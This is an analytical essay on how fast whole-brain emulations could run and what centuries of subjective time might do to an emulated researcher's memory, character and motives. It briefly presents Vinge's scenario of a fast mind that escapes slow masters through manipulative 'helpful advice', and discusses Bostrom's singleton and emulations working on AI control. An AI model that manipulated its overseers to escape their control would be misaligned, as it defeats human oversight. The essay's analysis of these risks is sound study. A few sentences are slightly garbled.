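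The fastest cortex simulation on conventional hardware that Senk and colleagues reviewed ran at twenty times biological speed, with about 100,000 simple neurons. In late 2025, a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku chose detail over size. Feng and colleagues report that this simulation of a mouse's whole cortex had nine million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes. It performed an estimated 7.31 petaflops, or about 800 million operations a second for each neuron, compared with fewer than 300,000 in the simulation on LineShine. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much more computation detailed neurons need, though it ignores any difference in speed between the two runs.

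None of these is an unaltered emulation of any individual person's or animal's whole brain. The LineShine simulation comes closest in size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It starts from brain scans, but these are magnetic resonance images, which cannot show single cells. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used the scans to estimate how strongly the blocks connect. The computer drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. The simulation therefore could not have any particular person's memories, and it could not acquire memories because its synapses never change.

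### What a higher speed would cost

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed and perhaps further. An emulation at k = 1,000 would then cost a thousand times as much per calendar hour as one at k = 1, but the same per subjective hour. The same money could instead run a thousand copies at human speed.

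Hanson gives his reasons in the book's chapter *Scales*. A brain does its work in parallel, so over a wide range of speeds, a faster emulation needs proportionally more hardware. Two comparisons suggest where this proportionality ends. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on circuit boards move at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these switching times, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson adds that the limit could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

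The bottom of the range depends on memory. An emulation at half speed needs half as much computing but just as much storage, so slowing it down stops saving money once storage becomes the main cost. Hanson used figures that Grace helped to collect (*Time flies when robots rule the earth*, 2015) to put that point between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. That estimate makes his claim about slow emulations fairly cautious.

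There is some evidence that the hardware needed grows in proportion to speed at the fast end too. Feng and colleagues tested strong scaling, which here means running the same brain faster on more hardware. With four times as many nodes, their whole-brain model ran nearly 3.8 times as fast. A model of half the brain did almost as well at first, but when they doubled its nodes again, to 18,432, it ran only about one and a half times as fast, because the processors had begun to wait for messages. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, describes this kind of limit. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the speed-up over one processor is 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n). When f is 99.9 per cent, even a million processors cannot give more than a thousandfold speed-up.

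The estimate of a million relies on hardware that no one has built at scale. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, so 10,000 of their cycles take 6.5 microseconds, and the same argument gives k = 3,100. Allowing 20 milliseconds per reaction is also generous. A model with steps of a tenth of a millisecond takes 200 steps in that time, which would leave only 50 cycles for each step.

The comparison of signal speeds assumes a computer the size of a brain, which would be very hard to cool. LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). At that efficiency, an ion-channel emulation at k = 1,000 would need about 190 million megawatts, many times the world's electricity production. This is mainly a limit of current hardware, because physics allows far more efficient computers. Sandberg cites the Landauer limit,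 the least energy a computer must dissipate to irreversibly erase one bit. If each operation erased a single bit at room temperature, the same emulation would need only about 29 kilowatts.

Heat also makes the delay problem worse. If heat limits how much computing fits into a cubic metre, a machine that runs k times faster needs k times the volume, and its width grows with the cube root of k. If a machine ten metres wide at human speed could stay that size, the 1.25-millisecond delay of the fastest long fibres would allow k = 25,000. Because it has to grow, its limit is near k = 2,000, when it is about 126 metres wide. Denser and cooler hardware would raise this limit. Hanson's proportional cost is therefore plausible for speeds up to perhaps a thousand, but a million would take a new kind of machine.

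How soon anyone could afford to run an emulation at high speed depends on which obstacle to emulation is overcome last. In Sandberg's model, which he says readers should treat very sceptically, computing power was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of the simulated futures. In those futures, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at human speed when the technology first works, so running one 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would cost at least a billion. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, computers may have improved for decades by then, and the first successful emulation could run very fast.

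### Simplifying the brain to save time

Simulating the brain in less detail can make an emulation faster on the same hardware, but this is a redesign because it changes F. For example, a project with just enough hardware to run the ion-channel model at human speed could instead run the simple-spike model at k = 10,000. The result might still talk like the original person, but it would be a redesigned emulation.

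Sandberg assumes that there is a level of detail at which a finer model would gain no fidelity and a coarser one would lack functions that matter. Engineers could safely leave out anything finer than that level, but nobody knows what it is, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to choose one that is too coarse.

It would be worrying to lose some of the features that modellers leave out today. Feng and colleagues omitted long-term plasticity because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Without it, a person might remember promises she made before her scan but forget any she made this morning. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin affect reward and mood, so an emulation without them might reason as well as before but not care about finishing anything. People disagree about how much of the body's chemistry matters. Zanichelli and colleagues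 describe one view that a person's basic temperament and drives depend on it, and another that lasting personality is in the brain's structure and hormones cause only passing states. If the second view is right, an engineer could simplify the hormones with much less risk.

Less obvious changes can have similar effects. The popular Izhikevich neuron model can behave differently when modellers change the length of the time step. Low-precision arithmetic can stop an emulated brain from learning. Just above 1, the numbers that the usual 16-bit format can represent are about 0.001 apart. If an experience should strengthen a synapse from 1 to 1.0001, the computer rounds the result back to 1. After a thousand such experiences, the synapse should be 10 per cent stronger, but it has not changed. AI chips reach their highest speeds with this kind of arithmetic or with even less precise formats.

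A short conversation would not reveal that a person has lost the ability to learn gradually from experience. The best check would be to run the detailed model and the simplified one side by side, with the same inputs, for months of subjective time. But the detailed ion-channel model, which the project found too slow, would take about 380 years to simulate one subjective month on LineShine. The engineers could instead compare the models on small pieces of brain tissue, although a change in what the person cares about might appear only in the whole brain.

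## What extra speed adds to a mind's abilities

Bostrom counts a fast enough emulation as a superintelligence, which he defines generally as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains (*Superintelligence*, chapter 3, p. 52). Whether speed alone can achieve this depends on how much of a task is thinking, and on whether the task needs more thinking of the same quality.

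### Bostrom's examples

Bostrom writes (p. 53) that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is sound, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would contain 40,000 subjective hours. That is about 4.6 years, counting nights and weekends, which is a normal length for a doctorate. At k = 1,000, roughly the most that a brain spread across a present-day supercomputer could reach, the same thesis would take 40 hours.

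He says that an emulation running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is roughly right, since eight hours would give it about 913 years.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. This is an overestimate, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be about 75 minutes for such a mind. The cup would have to fall nearly six metres to give it three hours. The error hardly matters, because the mind could still spend those 75 minutes planning how to catch the cup, although the robot arm it sent would move no faster than before.

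### Fifty thousand years in six months

Bostrom's most ambitious use of speed is a safety project with a six-month lead (p. 244), whose emulations work on the problem of controlling AI at k = 100,000. They gain fifty thousand subjective years, about ten times as long as writing has existed. With enough hardware, the emulations could get further by running many copies of themselves to work on separate parts of the problem. If the project also used its lead to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival could challenge, the team could have as much time as it wanted.

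The case holds only if the first emulations have the right characters, the hardware is fast enough, and nobody disturbs the work for the whole six months. It also assumes that the emulations would still be fit to work after so long a span, and that rivals would do nothing while one project pulled ahead. The six-month lead is only over other emulation projects. A company building AI by some other method wouldn't need an emulation and might finish a few weeks into that lead. Bostrom concludes that having emulations first would probably make the later arrival of AI less risky, but he finds it very unclear whether this outweighs the risks of the emulations themselves.

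In fifty thousand person-years, a single emulated researcher could spend ten years on an idea, find out that it fails, and start again with that lesson learned, five thousand times over. The world's millions of researchers put in as much work within days, but they do it in parallel rather than in sequence.

### Work that has to wait

Speeding up a researcher doesn't speed up anything she has to wait for. Suppose a project takes one year at human speed, that a share p of the year is pure thinking, and that she spends the rest waiting for things that happen at their own pace. If she runs k times faster, the thinking takes p/k of a year and the waiting still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by this factor:

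overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k).

This is Amdahl's law, with thinking in place of the work a computer can do in parallel. However large k becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 100,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 990 | 1,000 |

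If thinking makes up 90 per cent of the work, a mind running 1,000 times faster finishes only about ten times faster, and speeding it up another hundredfold makes almost no difference. If thinking makes up 99 per cent of the work, the mind running 1,000 times faster finishes about 91 times faster.

Nobody has measured p for whole professions, so the following values are only illustrations. Pure mathematics is the most favourable case, because a mathematician needs little beyond a digital library. If waiting takes up one hour in every thousand of her work at normal speed, she works about 500 times faster at k = 1,000. She would lose much of this gain if she had to wait for a colleague at normal speed to check each proof.

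Software looks similar, but a program under test runs on an ordinary computer, which doesn't speed up with the programmer. A programmer who spends four hours of a forty-hour week waiting for her programs to compile and run has a p of 0.9. At k = 1,000 she would finish the week's work in just over four hours, nearly all of it waiting. A ten-minute test would keep her waiting for a subjective week. She would probably raise p by learning to check her code by hand before running it, as programmers did when they handed in punched cards and got the results the next day.

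Laboratory biology gains the least from extra speed. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow and animals to breed, increasing k can at most halve the project's length. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, which is more than 57 subjective years at k = 1,000. An emulated biologist could ask her operator to pause her until the litter was born, which would spare her the wait but not make the litter arrive sooner.

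Research on emulation itself has the same problem. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, four people on the forum LessWrong discuss a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) to upload humans before 2040. They identify three main limits on how much AI could speed up the work: building equipment, running experiments, and working out what one has missed. A fast emulation would have plenty of time to work out what it had missed, but it would still have to wait for equipment and experiments.

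Thinking faster would not make a microscope scan faster, so a sped-up emulation would still have to wait for the data. Davidad estimates that imaging one human brain in ten years with light-sheet microscopes, which scan tissue that chemists have swollen to eleven times its width, would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Faster thinking might lead to a better method. Davidad estimates that 300 X-ray beamlines could do the job in the same ten years for about $3 billion, but only if the shape and size of a synapse reveal which receptor proteins it contains. He thinks someone has to measure the receptors to find out whether this is true.

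The formula treats the waiting as fixed, so it underestimates the benefit of speed wherever thought can replace an experiment or make it smaller. Sandberg suggests one such replacement in the dialogue. Researchers would take an artificial neural network whose function they know, convert it into a realistic model of brain tissue, simulate a scan of that tissue, and see whether their methods recover the original network. This turns laboratory work into software work, though the test can only include biology that somebody already understands. Bostrom similarly concedes in a note to his sixth chapter (p. 277) that where modelling can't replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to apparatus. He also suggests (p. 53) that fast minds would prefer digital work, or would handle matter with very small tools, because small limbs can move faster than large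 ones. Such tools would shorten some of the waiting, but they would not speed up biological processes such as a mouse's pregnancy.

If one per cent of research on controlling AI consists of waiting, for instance for a test system to finish training, then the formula gives only about fifty years of ordinary progress for six months at k = 100,000, rather than Bostrom's fifty thousand. To make even twenty-five thousand years of progress, the emulations could wait only about five minutes for each year's worth of work. Bostrom's figure is a correct count of subjective years, but it measures progress only on a problem that people can solve almost entirely in their heads.

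The same limit applies to the idea of a "speed explosion", which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that chip designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work. If the designers themselves run on the newest chips, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed. The process would slow well before that because the hardware has to be manufactured, as Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. If building each generation of chips takes three months, no doubling can take less than three months. Computers would then get at most sixteen times faster each year. That steady rate would still be extraordinary, but speed would never become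 infinite.

### A dog's mind at high speed

More time may not make a mind more capable, even for work that involves no waiting. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He thought fast minds could still be dangerous. He argued that a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, think of "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. But he called this kind of mind only "weakly superhuman", and expected a stronger kind to require redesign rather than just a higher clock speed. Imagining a dog's mind run at high speed, he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He suggested that a cleverly rewired dog might be different.

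Chalmers defines intelligence as independent of speed, so a mind that gets faster but changes in no other relevant way does not become more intelligent. He also doubts that emulation by itself leads to anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, because beyond a certain point, a better emulation is just a closer match to the same brain. But he allows that emulated people on fast hardware might invent a more intelligent machine much sooner than we would.

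Hutter asks who would notice if an emulated society sped up. The people inside would not notice if their whole world sped up with them. People outside could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. If one emulated woman ran at k = 1,000, an outsider who played back a recording of her at a thousandth of the speed would see an ordinary person having ordinary thoughts.

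Much of this dispute is about how much time a test of ability should allow. If the test allows unlimited subjective time, speed makes no difference to the result. If it allows one calendar day, an emulation running at k = 1,000 has 2.7 subjective years to learn the subject and may well beat the best human expert. Employers and governments work to calendar deadlines, so Bostrom's use of the word seems reasonable for their purposes. But Vinge's question remains for problems that no human could solve in any amount of time.

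One reply is that human thought is serial in a way that a dog's isn't. People can write down an intermediate result and build on it, so they can follow an argument with more steps than they could hold in mind at once. Hutter assumes that a computer could calculate everything in nature, including minds. If so, a patient person with pencil and paper could in principle work through the program of any greater mind, one operation at a time, which no dog could do at any speed. But this would be impractical. The lowest roadmap figure for a spiking model is 10¹⁸ operations to simulate one second of a human brain's activity. A person running at k = 1,000,000 who completed one operation per subjective second would need almost 32,000 calendar years to work through that one second, and she could do it all without understanding any of it. Serial thought is useful only when the person can follow each step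 and has some idea which step to try next.

The second difference is that an unaltered emulation gets better with practice, and a thousand subjective years would allow a great deal of it. This depends on the emulation being able to learn, and davidad says that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to form new memories. Commenters on the dialogue argued about how much that would matter. One expected that a gold medallist uploaded at the door of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would do about as well in the exam as the person. The reply was that most of the hard work had happened earlier, in months of study that changed the student's brain. An emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn might still know more string theory than any AI then available, but it would write no groundbreaking papers. Running it faster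 would exercise the same abilities over and over, a little like speeding up Vinge's dog.

Written records could partly make up for an emulation's forgetfulness. Davidad mentions "factored cognition", the idea that people can divide a hard problem into pieces so small that someone can solve each one without remembering the others. He is unsure whether this works, but if it does, an emulation could make progress by leaving notes for itself.

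Records are also the best evidence against the dog analogy. Human brains have probably changed little in the last fifty thousand years, but people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Bostrom (p. 48) attributes humanity's gains largely to language, writing and printing, along with a growing population and better organisation. Dogs have had a similar span of time and have not produced any literature.TShus, over a long period, human thought can produce something that the people who started it would not have understood. However, this progress took billions of people, who corrected one another and tested their ideas on the world. One person alone in a fast computer would have time to think and could keep notes, but she would have nobody else to criticise her ideas.

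It is still unclear whether some insights lie beyond any human brain, however fast it runs. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson reads Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster. If nothing could, most of the possible gain would come from speed. Chalmers thinks it rather implausible that evolution happened to stop at the limit of intelligence. He seems more likely to be right, since human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. In that case, there would still be a real gap between the fastest unaltered emulation and the best mind that someone could build.

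### A century of research without enhancement

The limits of extra speed matter most if faster thinking alone can't solve the problem of controlling AI. In the dialogue, jacobjacob describes the promise of davidad's plan as a way to "simply" run alignment researchers faster. These researchers try to make AI systems pursue goals that humans would accept. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a century of their research would take 36.5 days.

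In a comment on the dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that he did not think faster researchers would be enough. He put his hope in upgrading them after they were uploaded, which he expected to be workable but not trivial. Another commenter thought that a community of researchers without upgrades could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution, and that fast researchers could do whatever slower ones would eventually do, such as finding out how to upgrade people. Yudkowsky replied that he guessed the community would choose a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

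A third participant found this confusing and asked whether Yudkowsky meant today's researchers, or would say the same of the most careful tenth of them or of many copies of himself. The participant also asked whether he was assuming that someone would build the AI when the century ended, however unsure the researchers still were. The second question seems especially important, because a community that can delay until it is ready is much safer than an equally clever one with a deadline.

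Yudkowsky does not think the problem is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, he says we could probably build a safe AI if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work robustly. But a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as no longer believing that our civilisation would succeed with thirty to fifty years of hard work, unless it enhanced human intelligence first. These statements are compatible because the textbook's ideas have already worked in practice, and researchers who only think would have to pick them out from all the ideas that merely sound right.

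Davidad himself doubts that his plan would save the world even if the emulations could learn normally, and he says this is part of why he no longer pursues uploading. The commenter jbash adds that fast researchers might find nothing useful, or find something useful that everyone else ignores.

These are guesses by a few people in a comment thread, and nobody has tested them by isolating a community of researchers for a century. But Yudkowsky has identified a problem that the bottleneck formula leaves out. More time helps mathematicians because they can usually catch a faulty proof on paper. If researchers have no similar way to tell a good alignment plan from a bad one, a thousand more years may only make them more attached to the bad one. Tests on real AI systems would expose some of the mistakes, but running the researchers faster wouldn't shorten those tests. If testing made up one per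 cent of a century's work, even infinitely fast researchers would need a year to finish it.

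## What centuries of subjective time could do to a person

An emulation that does a century of research also has to live through that century. At k = 1,000, it experiences about 83 years in a calendar month. A researcher who was forty at her scan would have lived 123 years by the end of the first month, a year longer than the oldest person on record, and over 370 by the end of the fourth.

The worry is about how much subjective time passes. If she ran at k = 1,000 for one subjective week and then stopped, she would be a week older, and ten minutes would have passed outside.

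F includes learning, and nobody knows what a human brain's learning rules would do to a person over several hundred years. Her memory might fill up or overwrite itself. Her habits and beliefs might harden, she might get unbearably bored or lonely, or she might slowly come to care about different things.

### A brain older than any on record

Modellers can fit an emulation's learning rules only to brains that have lived a human lifespan. An unaltered emulation keeps applying those rules for as long as it runs, but nobody can check them against a 300-year-old brain because none has ever existed.

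Very small errors matter over centuries. Suppose a plasticity rule makes one group of synapses grow by 0.001 per cent a day more than it should. After ten subjective years those synapses are less than 4 per cent too strong, which testers could easily miss. After 300 years they are three times as strong as they should be, and after a thousand years nearly forty times. Living neurons have mechanisms that pull their activity back towards a normal level, and a good model would include them, but the modellers would have to get those right too.

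The modellers must also decide whether F includes the ageing of cells. In a living brain, neurons lose connections, the insulation around nerve fibres deteriorates and damaged proteins build up. If F includes all this, the researcher will probably have a failing brain within fifty subjective years, or 18 days at k = 1,000. If F leaves it out, her cells stay forty years old forever. That sounds better for her, but nobody has ever observed a brain in which learning accumulates for centuries while the tissue stays young. An engineer could call either version unaltered, since neither changes anything that the scan recorded.

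This choice also limits what we can learn from studies of old people. A woman of eighty has lived a long time, but her body has also aged, and she may have retired and lost her husband. Her emulation at the same subjective age might share only the long experience. Few studies try to separate these influences.

The only direct test would be to run somebody for 300 subjective years. At a speedup of k = 1,000 this takes less than four months, so it would be practical for a project. But the test subject would be a person, and if the test went badly, she might live with the harm for a century or two of subjective time.

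### Memory that fills up or overwrites itself

An unaltered emulation has to store centuries of experience in much the same 100 trillion synapses. Raw capacity may not be the main problem. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. If every synapse could hold one bit independently, the brain could store 100,000 such lifetimes.

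However, many memories in a brain share the same synapses, so learning something new can disturb something old. In John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, a network of N simple neurons can store about 0.14 × N random patterns, so 1,000 neurons hold about 140. If the network learns many more than that, it loses the old patterns along with the new ones. Giorgio Parisi (1986), in *A Memory Which Forgets*, found that a modest change to the learning rule, limiting the strength of synapses, prevents this collapse. The network can then keep learning indefinitely, and new patterns gradually erase the oldest.

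Healthy old people don't suddenly lose all their memories, so human brains seem closer to Parisi's network than to Hopfield's. Both models are far simpler than a brain, but they suggest that the researcher at 400 could still learn and would remember very little of her first century.

If an emulation forgot her first century, she could lose much of what her sponsor relied on. She might have joined the project because of her children, or because of a promise to a colleague who was frightened of AI. She could look this up in her diary. But people often act on what moves them, and reading that she once loved someone would hardly move her as the memory did.

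### Habits and beliefs that harden

Hanson expects minds to decline with experience even on perfect hardware. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, he argues that brains, like other complex systems, lose flexibility as they adapt to a particular environment. He estimates that an emulation's productivity peaks at a subjective age of fifty or more, and that within "a subjective few centuries" it can no longer compete with younger emulations and has to retire.

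Hanson is judging whether emulations can compete for jobs, so his prediction is milder than it may sound. A retired emulation could be as sane, kind and honest as ever, but too set in her ways to be worth the cost of fast hardware. Inflexibility also matters less when little changes, and a researcher running at k = 1,000 would get only five weeks of outside news in a subjective century. Only her own field would change quickly, because she and her colleagues would be changing it. She might have to abandon an approach she had worked on for eighty years, which is what an inflexible mind would find hardest.

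Some mental rigidity might even be welcome to someone worried about an emulation's motives, since a mind that resists new ideas may also resist new goals. But it would hold on to a grudge or a mistaken belief just as firmly.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) put the decline earlier. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in the 2080s and trains to serve human purposes. Her psychology ages even though her hardware doesn't. If OpenMind runs her for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset, her performance drops drastically, so the company keeps rolling her back to earlier, more productive states.

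Emma is fictional, and the philosophers use her to ask how a company may treat such a being, not to predict how minds age. They cite Hanson's book for her decline, so the two dates are not independent estimates. She is also a heavily altered emulation, since OpenMind makes her by averaging the scans of thousands of people and then adjusts her parameters over millions of subjective years. That leaves Hanson's argument by analogy, which is reasonable but doesn't establish whether the decline should start after one century or five.

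There is some evidence that learning alone can slow a mind. In *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014), Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues trained simple computer models of learning on different amounts of language, to represent younger and older adults. Nothing in the models aged, yet those trained on more language recognised words more slowly, as older people do. On a common memory test, older people learn a sensible word pair such as "baby" and "cries" nearly as well as the young, but do much worse with an arbitrary pair such as "obey" and "inch". The researchers attributed this to learning too, since older people have had decades to learn that "obey" and "inch" are unrelated and must overcome that knowledge.

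If this is right, an emulation with permanently young cells would still become slower at finding a name or learning an arbitrary code. These faults are tolerable in a researcher who also knows far more than she used to. However, the simulations show only that accumulated learning could cause this slowing. In living people the neurons age as well, and the models don't show how much of the decline comes from each cause, or whether the slowing would continue at the same rate at 300, when she might have read five times as much as any human being.

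### Boredom and the Makropulos argument

The best-known case against a very long life comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek. She took an elixir of life at 42 and has remained that age for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

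Williams thinks anyone who lived forever would face Elina's problem. People have reasons to go on living because they have what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as wanting not to be hungry, matter only if one is going to be alive anyway. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still oneself and it still serves the desires that made one want to continue. Williams argues that no endless life can meet both conditions. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, it is unclear why the woman she was at 42 should care about that future.

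An emulated woman who was 42 at her scan would reach Elina's age in less than four months at k = 1,000. Williams's dilemma would then be a practical problem for a project that relied on her motives. She may stop caring about the work if she stays the person the sponsor chose, but if she finds new things to care about, she may no longer be that person.

John Martin Fischer's reply, *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can has no reason to climb it again. But Fischer argues that other pleasures, including good food, music, sex and prayer, need never become dull if there is enough variety and time between them. He also points out that we accept changes of character within an ordinary life. A young woman can look forward to being seventy even though she knows she will want different things by then, as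 long as she changes gradually and for reasons she can respect.

I find nothing in Williams's argument that

 rules out such a life, a reader persuaded by Fischer might say. That seems fair as far as the woman's happiness goes, but a safety project needs something narrower. It needs her to go on wanting to solve the problem of controlling AI. She could enjoy her music and her dinners for a thousand years and still lose interest in the problem after eighty. Research does at least supply new questions, which climbing the same mountain does not.

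Forgetting would also help prevent boredom. If new memories gradually erase old ones, a novel she read two centuries ago is new to her again. But forgetting raises the risk that she loses her original reasons for working.

### How far people change in one lifetime

Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind cares about, whether or not its earlier self would approve. No study has followed people for centuries, but psychologists have measured personality over several decades. Personality is only a rough stand-in for values, because a person can remain just as conscientious while devoting herself to a different cause.

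Researchers mostly measure two kinds of personality change, which *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* explains. Mean-level change is a change in a group's average, as when people generally become more conscientious with age. Rank-order change is a change in people's positions within the group, as when the most conscientious person at twenty is only average at sixty. Psychologists measure rank-order stability by correlating people's earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means that the earlier scores don't predict the later ones.

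*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study of average personality change. It combines eight long-running surveys from four countries, with 166,971 participants, and estimates how the average person at 90 differs from the average person at 15. It measures the difference in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another.

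| Trait | Change from age 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

Most of these changes would be reassuring in a colleague. They fit Hanson's prediction that older emulations will be calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious. He also expects them to be more open, but the surveys suggest that people become less open with age. Part of the change may come from ageing bodies, since health limitations increased more than anything else the team measured.

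Simply extending these trends would be a mistake. Extraversion fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the researcher would be more than ten standard deviations less extraverted after a thousand years, which is far outside the human range. The changes also reverse at times. Average conscientiousness rose and fell by a total of 1.9 standard deviations but ended only half a standard deviation higher.

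Averages can't show how much one person differs from the rest, so the rank-order studies matter more for a project that has picked a particular person. The longest is *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016). In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. Sixty-three years later, 174 of those pupils rated themselves on the same scales, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. For none of the six characteristics did the later ratings have a significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings, and the highest correlation was 0.12. A more complex model, which tried to remove the biases of each group of raters, gave correlations of 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but only the first was statistically significant.

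The comparison between ages 14 and 77 misses a good deal of real stability, because the teachers rated each characteristic only once and different people did the rating in old age. Even when the ratings were all made at 77, the participants' ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with those by people who knew them well. Adolescents also change faster than adults, and a project would presumably scan an adult.

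*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) avoided the change of raters by comparing 1,795 Americans' descriptions of themselves in high school with their descriptions fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Studies that begin in adulthood find more stability. Harris and colleagues cite one that followed men from middle age to an average age of 77 and found thirty-year correlations of 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the scale. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80.

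The largest summary of research on personality stability is *Personality Stability and Change*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues. Its analysis of rank-order stability, which is how consistently people keep their position on a trait relative to others, covers 189 studies and more than 170,000 people. It found that this stability increases through early life and levels off in young adulthood. Earlier research had put the peak later and found a decline in old age. An emulation whose cells don't age might escape that decline if brain deterioration causes it.

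### From sixty years to a thousand

The implications of these studies for a 300-year-old depend on whether the correlation keeps falling or eventually levels off. If people keep changing at a steady rate, it shrinks by the same proportion every year and approaches zero. If some part of personality never changes, it levels off above zero.

A study of medical students, *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, shows how hard it is to tell whether personality changes steadily or part of it stays fixed. The average correlation between students' earlier and later trait scores was 0.68 over the first half of their training and 0.69 over the second. If traits changed steadily and were measured perfectly, the correlation over all six years should be the product of the two, about 0.47. It was 0.56. Part of personality may stay fixed, but steady change would give the same results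 if the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.83, because measurement error lowers the six-year correlation once and the product twice.

The same problem appears over a lifetime. Let r be the correlation, after correction for error, between a person's traits at the scan and her traits t years later. Two simple formulas both give the 0.31 that Damian and colleagues found at fifty years:

steady decay: r = e^(−0.0234t)

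decay to a floor: r = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−0.0397t)

| Subjective years | Steady decay | Decay to a floor of 0.2 | What studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.80 (Atherton and colleagues) |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.74 (men from middle age) |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 (Damian and colleagues) |
| 63 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.22 and 0.26 for the two most stable traits (Harris and colleagues) |
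| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | none |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.20 | none |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.20 | none |

This comparison is rough because the samples differ in age and method, and not all the studies corrected for error. Even ideal data would hardly help. Researchers would need to follow about 5,000 people with perfect questionnaires to distinguish 0.23 from 0.27 at 63 years. The formulas diverge clearly only after a century, and by then the participants would have died.

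Suppose a project picks a woman who is two standard deviations more conscientious than average, which puts her in the top two or three per cent. If the average doesn't change, the best guess after a hundred subjective years is that she is 0.2 standard deviations above it with steady decay, or 0.4 with a floor. After a thousand years, the best guess is still 0.4 with a floor, but with steady decay the project might as well have picked someone at random. That needn't be a disaster, since a random person is usually decent.

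An emulation's personality could be more stable than a living person's, because its neuron equations and learning rules never change. If these give the emulation a cheerful or anxious temperament, they will keep returning it to that temperament. But living people may owe some of their stability to genes that stay active throughout life, steady jobs, and friends who expect them to behave as usual, and an emulation might lack all of these.

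### Drift that a person approves of

People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. A researcher who held exactly the same opinions after 300 years of thought would have wasted her time. Some writers therefore doubt that drift is harmful when the person endorses it.

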